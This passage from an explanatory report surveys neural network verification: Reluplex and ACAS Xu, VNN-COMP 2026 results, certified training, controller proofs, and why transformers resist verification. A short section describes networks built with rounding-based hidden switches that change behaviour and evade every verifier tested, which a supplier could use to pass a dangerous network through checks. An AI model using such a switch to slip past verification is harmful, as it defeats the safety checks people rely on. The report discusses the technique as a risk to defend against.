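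Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, also called Reluplex, that puts off splitting as long as possible. Suppose the question is whether the two-unit network can output at least ½ when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every quantity at 0 and raises y to ½. Now y no longer equals the sum of the units' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to ½ as well. That output no longer matches the unit's input, so it raises the input, and with it x, to ½. The second unit's input is now −½, which matches its output of 0. Every constraint holds, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex has found it without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough.

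General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, Z3 found no answers within four hours each, the best of the other general solvers found three, and Reluplex found all eight. Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for flying:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 networks | 0 | 4 |
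| In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| If it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six further properties, each of a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be harmless and came from a fault in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. The refutation in the last row exposed a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

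Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for robustness around five inputs. For one of them, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's units altered the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 did. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because that proof requires comparing two copies of the network.

The proofs cover the advice in the situations they describe. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on aircraft motion to prove that collisions are avoided.

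Verification has become much faster since 2017, when the 41 proofs in the first row took more than four days of computing. The 2026 competition included 186 tests of the same networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. Three verifiers solved all of them, many in two or three seconds.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives the broadest view of what is possible. In 2026 it had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool got 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of instances scored 100. The main track had 24 sets and 3,373 instances:

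| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 52.7% | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in the smaller extended track, which brings its share to 94.2 per cent of the whole competition. It had won the year before as well, when only seven tools took part to the end, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

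These percentages depend heavily on which instances the organisers included. Nearly a third of the main track was 1,080 instances about tiny text classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them, the share it solved falls to 90.9 per cent. Disproving a property also counts as solving an instance, and 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers in the main track were counterexamples. SuperSimple, which only searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved almost half of the instances. It is meant partly to show which sets have become too easy.

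The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. They could build on published methods, including the adjustable slopes of α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck came within 3 per cent of the score of a program that several universities had developed for years, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. Anyone can check its counterexamples by running the network on them, but a user who relies on its proofs has to trust code that an AI system wrote.

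### Why the number of weights can mislead

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. This sounds far beyond the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 each, but the number of weights says little about how hard a proof is:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | Four tools proved at least 15 |
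| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | Five tools solved all 32 |
| Drone controller with stability function | 275 | 6 | 80 | Two tools solved all 80, and no other tool proved any |

The difficulty of verification depends mostly on how many units can be positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. If the inputs vary so little that hardly any unit can change sign, the network is almost linear over that set and bound propagation is nearly exact, however many weights there are. Some of the VGG-16 instances allowed only a single pixel to change. In another set of instances, the verifier had to determine whether a classifier with up to 7.4 million weights would still recognise an object if a robot's camera moved slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of those 100 instances.

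The lattice networks are misleading for another reason. Their designer converted them into a standard format that more tools can read, and the conversion filled the weight tables with zeros. The remaining weights process only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small squares. The drone controller has few weights, but its proofs have to cover large regions of possible states instead of the inputs near one example.

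Verifiers can also fail because of the type of unit a network uses. On 45 instances about recognising traffic signs, with networks that reduce most quantities to plus or minus 1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved that the property held in any instance. Saying that a network of a certain size has been verified is therefore informative only if the claim also states the property, how many inputs vary and how far they vary.

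### Training networks to be easier to prove

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training improves both the network's outputs on the training examples and the worst outputs that the calculated bounds allow when those examples are slightly altered. If the bounds are crude intervals, the two-unit network would be penalised for an output of 2, which it can never produce. Training therefore favours weights for which crude bounds are accurate, and this excludes many functions that would classify images well.

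Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks. Training combined interval bounds with examples altered to mislead the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the label. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A change of 2/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move by up to two of its 255 steps, which people can hardly see.

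| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
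| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training a network so that its labels can be proved robust substantially reduces its accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The best network here for certified accuracy labels 83.54 per cent correctly, and has a proof for about four in five of those. If the permitted change to each image is four times as large, only about a third of the images get a correct label with a proof.

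Some of the loss may come from the verifier running out of time. If every image on which it did so were correctly labelled and robust, the normal network's certified accuracy at 2/255 would rise from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent, and the wide network's from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent. The wide network could therefore be more robust than the normal one, despite its lower certified accuracy. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks ran out of time, after almost 35 days of computing in total. The competition drew 60 instances from these networks, 36 of them very slow or previously unsolved, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

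Even perfect certified accuracy would not guarantee correct answers on photographs taken from another angle or in fog, because those changes alter many pixels by far more than 2/255. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of the input and takes the network's most common answer, works on larger networks but gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Proofs about neural controllers

When a network steers a machine, each decision affects the network's next input, so a proof about single outputs is not enough. Control engineers have long solved this problem for ordinary controllers by finding a function that summarises how far the machine is from where it should be.

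Suppose a cart is x metres from its target, and at each step a controller moves it halfway there. Let V(x) be the distance to the target, which the two-unit network computes. Each step halves V. Since V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, the cart approaches the target from any starting point. A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function. The verifier has to check only one step from every state, and the conclusion then holds for any number of steps.

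A barrier function works the same way but proves that a machine never enters a forbidden state. It marks out a region that contains no forbidden states. If every step from inside the region also ends inside it, a machine that starts there can never leave. For the cart, the region could be all positions within one metre of the target.

For complicated machines, researchers train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov or barrier function. They combine these with a model of the machine's motion into one larger network, and a verifier checks the conditions as it would any other property. Training can produce a function that fails the conditions in places, but this is harmless if the verifier finds every failure before anyone uses the function.

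The 80 drone instances in the 2026 competition use this method. They simplify the flight of a four-rotor drone to two dimensions, so six numbers describe its position, tilt and speeds. Each instance covers the states in which V lies between two given values, which form a ring around the target. The verifier has to prove that the stability conditions hold throughout the ring. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved this for 68 rings and found counterexamples in the other 12. A counterexample shows that this V does not prove stability there, but another function might, so it does not show that the drone would crash.

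In these instances, a neural network trained to approximate the usual equations also computes the drone's motion. This made the problem simpler for verifiers, because the whole problem consists of ReLU units. But the proof applies only to the approximation. To extend it to the original equations, someone would have to prove a limit on the difference between the two and show that the conditions still hold with that error included. Applying it to a real drone also requires knowing how much wind, worn rotors and sensor errors can make the drone's motion differ from what the equations predict.

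Another set contains 12 barrier-like functions for common control problems with two to six state variables. The verifier had to show, over the whole permitted range of states, that the region defined by each function contains no forbidden states and that the machine cannot leave it. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. The developers supply each problem's function in two versions, from before and after further training, so the refuted ones may be mostly the earlier versions.

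Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify because nobody can specify every image a camera might produce. One set of 60 instances concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, and in 59 of them they proved that the steering command stays close to the value given by a simple formula. The proofs cover every image the generator produces within the stated limits, but a real camera may capture things the generator never produces, such as a puddle or a parked vehicle.

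### When a proof about a network is wrong

The methods described so far are sound if computers calculate with exact numbers. But nearly all networks and verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. With the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. A program that then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. The order of addition can differ between processors, and even between two runs on the same graphics processor.

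Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex was not strictly sound because of rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have avoided these but would have been at least ten times slower. Instead, Reluplex measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and recalculated its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. This makes a wrong result less likely but cannot rule one out.

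In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in verifiers. They found inputs for which a trained network violated robustness properties that a supposedly exact verifier had certified. They also built networks for which a verifier based on approximate bounds gave wrong results.

Some verifiers protect against their own rounding errors by always rounding limits outwards. PyRAT's developers report that it does this on ordinary processors. But Attila Szász and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that such limits are guaranteed to contain the network's exact output, not the output it gives in use, which includes rounding errors. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the calculations. A sum like the one with 100,000,000 can serve as a hidden switch. None of the verifiers they tested detected the change in behaviour. A developer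 is unlikely to build such a switch by accident, but a supplier could build one deliberately to get a dangerous network through verification.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which verifier is right when two disagree. The 2026 competition required each counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but no other tool lost points for claiming a proof. This seems to have happened at least once. On 50 instances involving a network for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. At least one property therefore counts as both proved and refuted, and none of the three tools lost points.

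Ordinary programming errors also cause wrong results. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers in the main track, partly because a late mistake in its code corrupted the counterexamples it output. Corrupted counterexamples are easy to detect, but a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the competition may miss a false proof when counterexamples are hard to find.

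SoundnessBench addresses this with networks containing deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods have difficulty finding, so a faulty verifier may report that the property is true. Of the 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14 and refuted 45, with one wrong answer. PyRAT also proved 14 but refuted only 7 and left the others undecided, which is the right response when a verifier can't settle a question. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The results do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers would have led a user to trust an unsafe network.

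A surprising result from ACT, which finished tenth overall, shows why such tests matter. The tool reported proofs for all 200 instances about small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. This may be a real advance, or ACT may have a fault that no other tool could expose. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so somebody should check these proofs before relying on them.

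### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could provide a certificate with each proof, just as a language model can submit a Lean proof to a kernel. The certificate lists the cases and gives a reason why each one contains no counterexample. For the claim that y is at most 1 in the two-unit network, it would contain two cases:

1. If x is at least 0, then y = x. Since x ≤ 1, y cannot exceed 1.
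2. If x is at most 0, then y = −x. Since x ≥ −1, y cannot exceed 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possible x and that each contradiction follows. For a larger network, each case comes with a list of numbers. Multiplying the case's inequalities by these numbers and adding the results produces an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the right numbers may take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add. It can use exact fractions because it performs far fewer steps than the verifier did. The checker is also a much smaller program than the verifier, so people could inspect it or prove it correct.

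Katz and colleagues suggested such certificates in 2017. Several groups have since worked on producing them, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in VNN-COMP is a long-term goal. One obstacle is their size. The 2017 proofs of the first ACAS Xu property needed about 1.5 million splits, and a certificate has to account for all the resulting cases. Better bounds reduce the number of cases but make the justification for each case more complicated.

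With certificates, it would no longer matter whether α,β-CROWN has a bug or an AI system wrote Vibecheck. But a certificate in exact arithmetic describes the network without rounding errors, so it does not solve the problem that Szász and colleagues raised. For some properties, a safety margin would help. If a developer can show that rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output stays below 0.999 guarantees that the computed output stays below 1. The two-unit network cannot have such a margin because its exact output can reach 1, and a hidden switch in a network could make the rounding error very large. The guarantee therefore has to specify the hardware, the precision and the permitted orders of calculation, and a later change to any of them may require a new proof.

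## Why are language models so much harder to verify?

Verifiers can prove properties of networks that classify photographs or advise pilots, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are still largely out of reach, according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). The 2026 competition had a benchmark with two image-classifying transformers of at most 76,000 weights each, which the benchmark's designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. Randomness in language models accounts for only a small part of the difficulty, although people often give it as the explanation.

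### Is randomness the problem?

A language model's network calculates the same probabilities every time it receives the same text, apart from rounding differences. Chance enters when a program uses those probabilities to pick a token, and the program usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. Reusing the seed, or always picking the most likely token, makes the model give the same answer to the same prompt, but neither makes it easier to prove how the model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried.

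Software can also prove things about systems that really are random. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates how likely an event is from a description of the system. For example, suppose that after each ordinary word, a simple text generator writes another ordinary word with probability 0.6, stops with probability 0.39, and writes a forbidden word with probability 0.01. Let p be the probability that the forbidden word ever appears. It appears either immediately or after another ordinary word, when the situation is the same as before:

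p = 0.01 + 0.6p, so p = 0.025

This figure of 2.5 per cent covers texts of every length.

The calculation is easy because the generator's next step depends only on the last word. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion such pairs, each needing an equation, which is a large number but not an impossible one. A modern model's next token depends on the whole text so far, so each text needs its own equation.

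That long memory also makes the model useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, one beginning with "She" and the other with "He", that both continue "lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If those are the only options and the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

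Randomness affects which claims can be true. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and in exact arithmetic every token's probability is above zero. A model that samples from all its tokens can therefore produce any text, so the claim "the chatbot never promises a refund to a passenger who accepted rebooking" is false. The developer has to prove that the probability of such a promise is below some limit, or prevent the program from choosing unlikely tokens.

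### Sets of sentences have no simple shape

Verifiers already handle sets of inputs much larger than the set of all 20-token texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, such texts. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, there are about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, possible images. The verifier α,β-CROWN has proved for thousands of photographs that a network labels all these variations correctly.

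The verifier can do this because the set is simple, with a lower and an upper limit for each colour value. Sentences with the same meaning do not form such a set. Replacing "accepted" with "declined" in a question about a refund changes one word and reverses the right answer, while rewording the whole question may leave the answer the same.

A language model does turn its tokens into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a verifier can put limits on those. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition works this way. It concerns small classifiers that could serve as filters for a larger system. One set of sentences is about users asking whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other is about medical safety. Ladner and colleagues describe how the designers built each test:

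1. They took a sentence from the class that the filter should recognise and made variations of it by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it.
2. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to represent the variations as points in a space with 30 dimensions.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

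The classifier has one layer of 128 ReLU units and about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved every test, but the proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, the far larger network that converts each sentence into the vector the classifier takes as input.

The box also may not match a set of sentences with the same meaning. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and two wordings of a question land at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), where a question with a different meaning might land. A third wording of the original question might land outside the box, at (2, 1), and the proof would not apply to it. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there could be an input that nobody could enter as text.

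### Can a program decide what a transformer will accept?

Transformers are hard to verify even if a developer ignores meaning and asks only whether any text makes the model give a certain output. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every transformer encoder that accepts or rejects text without sampling. Many verification tasks include this question. For example, to prove that a network accepts a message only if a value follows every key, a verifier has to rule out any accepted message in which a key has no value.

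The proof uses a puzzle in which a player lays square tiles in rows, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The rules specify which tiles may be side by side, which may be one above the other, and which must come first and last. For any computer program, the rules can be chosen so that each row represents the contents of the computer's memory at one step, and the next row represents them one step later. The rules can also let the last tile fit only when the program stops, so that the puzzle has a solution exactly when the program stops. A method that could always determine whether a solution exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

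A transformer can check a solution to the puzzle if someone writes it out as a text, row by row. The tiles then have these positions in the text:

```
1
2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9  10
```

The tile at position 5 is in the third row, so the next tile in its column is three places later, at position 8. In general, a tile in row r is followed in its column by the tile r places later. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position use information from another, can find both the next tile in the column and the next tile in the row. Sälzer and colleagues show that four layers are enough to check all the rules. The transformer then accepts at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

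Their proof uses hardmax, a simplified kind of attention in which each position uses only the best-matching positions. Softmax attention, which language models normally use, gives every position some weight. The 2024 paper left the softmax case open, but later results have largely settled it. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed that transformers can test whether the numbers of different letters in a text satisfy any polynomial condition, such as a² + b² = c². If a program could decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, it could also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers,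 and describes the one-layer case as open.

### What changes with fixed precision and limited length

These proofs assume that a transformer can use more precise numbers for longer texts. Real hardware uses a fixed number of binary digits, which makes the question decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if a fixed-precision transformer whose position markers repeat accepts any text at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network. This is because some passages in a longer text can be cut without changing the result. A program could therefore, in principle, try every text up to that length.

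The search can still be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a small transformer that accepts only lists numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary. At the end of each entry, the transformer uses attention to check that the number is one higher than in the previous entry. With four digits, the shortest accepted list has 16 entries, and with 20 digits it has more than a million. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such lists to construct transformers of moderate size whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Checking whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard in the worst case.

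| Texts and arithmetic | Difficulty of finding an accepted text, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any length, precision that grows with the text | Undecidable |
| Any length, fixed precision (Sälzer and colleagues) | Decidable, but the time can grow exponentially with the network's size |
| Any length, fixed precision (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Decidable, but the memory needed can also grow exponentially |
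| Limited length, comparable with the network's size | NP-complete |

The two middle rows differ because they concern different designs of transformer.

The last row is the most relevant to deployed models, which all have a maximum text length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that even two attention layers can make this case hard. But in this classification it is no harder than finding a counterexample for a ReLU network, which verifiers can often do. The theorems therefore cannot fully explain why language models are harder to verify than the networks that people have verified.

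Language models are harder to verify partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and simple bounds treat them as independent. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic places x × x between −1 and 1, although a square cannot be negative. Over dozens of layers, such errors can make the bounds too loose to be useful.

State space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, have similar limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) found that satisfiability (whether any input makes the network accept) is undecidable in general, NP-complete for short texts, and decidable but still hard with fixed precision.

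### Can a system verify that it has understood its rules?

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, argues that an AI system faces a computational barrier when it tries to verify its own interpretation of its instructions. In one example, a system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each requirement has two possible meanings:

- "Helpful" means giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
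- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means not sharing data or not recording conversations.

Two constraints limit the combinations. A system that gives users what they request must record conversations, and one that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Young asks whether at least one of the 2ⁿ combinations of n ambiguous terms satisfies every constraint. Young proves that this problem is NP-complete by turning each variable of a 3-SAT instance into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint.

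The theorem is correct, but the problem is essentially 3-SAT with the terms renamed. It contains no neural network, and it assumes that somebody has already written the constraints in logic. Young also concludes that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot have verified its interpretation completely, but this doesn't follow from a worst-case theorem. The example has only eight combinations to test, and solvers often finish much larger puzzles quickly. If the rules stay the same, a developer could also run the test once, before any user asks a question.

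A more basic problem is that five of the eight combinations in the example satisfy both constraints. A program could answer Young's question almost instantly by finding any one of them, without any information about which one the developer meant. Young recognises this and proposes a stricter test, in which all the consistent interpretations must agree on the terms that matter for safety. If they disagree, the system should stop and ask a person. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but the interpretations could still agree on a wrong answer if the constraints were wrong.

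### The probability of a long answer

A program can calculate the probability of one answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But the probability that an answer promises a refund is the sum of the probabilities of every answer that does so. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁴⁰, possible answers of 200 tokens. The simple generator needed only one equation because all its texts continued in the same way after an ordinary word. A language model may continue differently after each beginning, so a program cannot safely treat different beginnings as one case.

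For short answers, listing the most likely answers may be enough. If the program finds harmless answers whose probabilities add up to 0.95, the probability of a harmful answer is at most 0.05. But even if every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The program would need more than 10¹⁹ such answers to reach 0.95.

Verification is even harder when a model reasons before it answers. The probability that it gives 83 × 97 as the factors of 8,051 depends on all the reasoning it might write first, including reasoning that contains mistakes. Developers therefore usually estimate such probabilities from samples of the model's output.

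### When the same prompt gives different answers

A proof about a model also has to describe the calculation that the server actually performs. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the token probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a program that always takes the more likely token may write "yes" when the server is quiet and "no" when it is busy. The rest of the answer can then differ completely. If the program samples tokens at random instead, fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because a small change in the probabilities can make the same random number select a different token.

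This is why Bergsträßer and colleagues limit their claim about fixed-precision arithmetic to one fixed order of calculation. Ladner and colleagues also accept that other software might give different verdicts on borderline counterexamples in the competition. A company that runs a language model could make its server use the same order for every batch size, though this would usually slow the server down. A proof for that order would then apply to every user of the server.

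### Truth and harm depend on more than the text

Even unlimited computing power would not remove the need for a specification. The properties specified for the collision-avoidance networks were comparisons between a few numbers. A specification of truth for a language model would have to determine which texts are true. No list of permitted texts can do this, because "Your flight was delayed four hours" is true for one passenger and false for another. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on who receives it and how they use it.

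Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, offers a theorem that no specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm can be complete. If O is the true answer about what is harmful and S is the specification, the theorem states

I(O; S) < H(O)

Here H(O) measures how uncertain O is, and I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; S) is no larger than H(O). It is strictly smaller only if the specification leaves some uncertainty about O, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Young's conclusion is plausible, but the inequality gives it little support.

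A developer could use a classifier trained to recognise harmful text as the specification, but a proof would then inherit the classifier's mistakes, as with the network that defined "pedestrian".

Some useful properties concern only the text, such as never revealing a particular password. A filter can check every output for the password without any proof about the network. Proofs would be more valuable for properties that no single output can show, such as giving the same advice regardless of the user's name.

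### Must a trained model make errors?

Some claims about language models cannot be proved because they are false. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued on statistical grounds in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that training produces models that state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large collection of text but have not been trained further as assistants.

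Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model can act as a judge if a program accepts each statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of statements this judge gets wrong, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

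error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often statements from the training source do. The proof takes three steps:

1. The judge's mistakes are accepted errors and rejected valid statements. Each kind comes from half of the test, so 2m is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects.
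2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. The model's total probability of generating one of them is therefore at least the share of errors accepted.
3. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model generates a statement below the threshold. Such a statement is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The total for the valid ones is at most |V|/|E|.

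Adding these limits shows that 2m is no more than the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ, which is the inequality above.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. If the birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no basis for judging a date, so m is large for such questions.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and corrections for sample size from this figure. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples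 but 7.7 per cent with one million.

The birthday result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. It also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The result is informative only if δ is small. Standard training tends to make it small, because otherwise adjusting the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. The assumption that the training text is error-free favours the model, since real text contains mistakes that the model may repeat.

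The 2023 version also used "fact" in an unusual sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the word meant any statement the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that is not in Wikipedia.

A system can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors if the database were correct, but it would imitate the training text poorly, so δ would be large. Further training can also teach a language model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, since nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

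"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right. This should reduce errors, but it cannot guarantee that none remain, because the model's estimate of its chances may be wrong.

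### What the worst-case theorems leave open

The undecidability theorems, like Rice's theorem for programs, still allow proofs about a particular language model. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange acknowledge that a verifier could be useful even if it sometimes stops without an answer.

The transformers in the hardness proofs are also unusual, because researchers built them to check tile puzzles or count to enormous numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot contain such counters and so may be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact constructions. Trained language models may be easier to verify than the worst cases, but nobody has shown this for a large one.

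For some narrow uses, a complete check is already possible. Suppose the airline's chatbot receives only a form with ten yes-or-no fields, which allows 1,024 possible prompts. If the server always picks the most likely token and keeps its order of calculation fixed, a program can run every prompt and compare each decision with the refund rule. If every decision matches, the model applies the rule correctly to every possible form, however many weights it has. But if the form also has a field for a 20-token comment, each of the 1,024 prompts can include about 10⁹⁴ different comments, which is too many to test.

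## What can be guaranteed about a model that samples its answers?

The airline's form can't be tested completely because it includes a free-text comment, but the developer can still test a random sample of forms. If the chatbot handles 10,000 randomly chosen real forms and never promises a refund to a passenger who accepted rebooking, that result supports a statistical guarantee about future forms. Other methods give stronger guarantees about narrower questions, such as how a model responds to one prompt or whether one answer is correct.

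### What 10,000 clean tests establish

If the chatbot breaks the rule with probability p on each form, the probability that n independent tests find no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that n tests find no violation is below 5 per cent once the true violation rate p exceeds about 3/n, which is 0.03 per cent for 10,000 tests. If 10,000 tests find no violation, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the chatbot breaks the rule on at most 0.03 per cent of forms. The 95 per cent describes the test, which would find a violation at least 95 per cent of the time if the true rate were higher.

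A rate of 0.03 per cent still allows 300,000 violations in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a violation.

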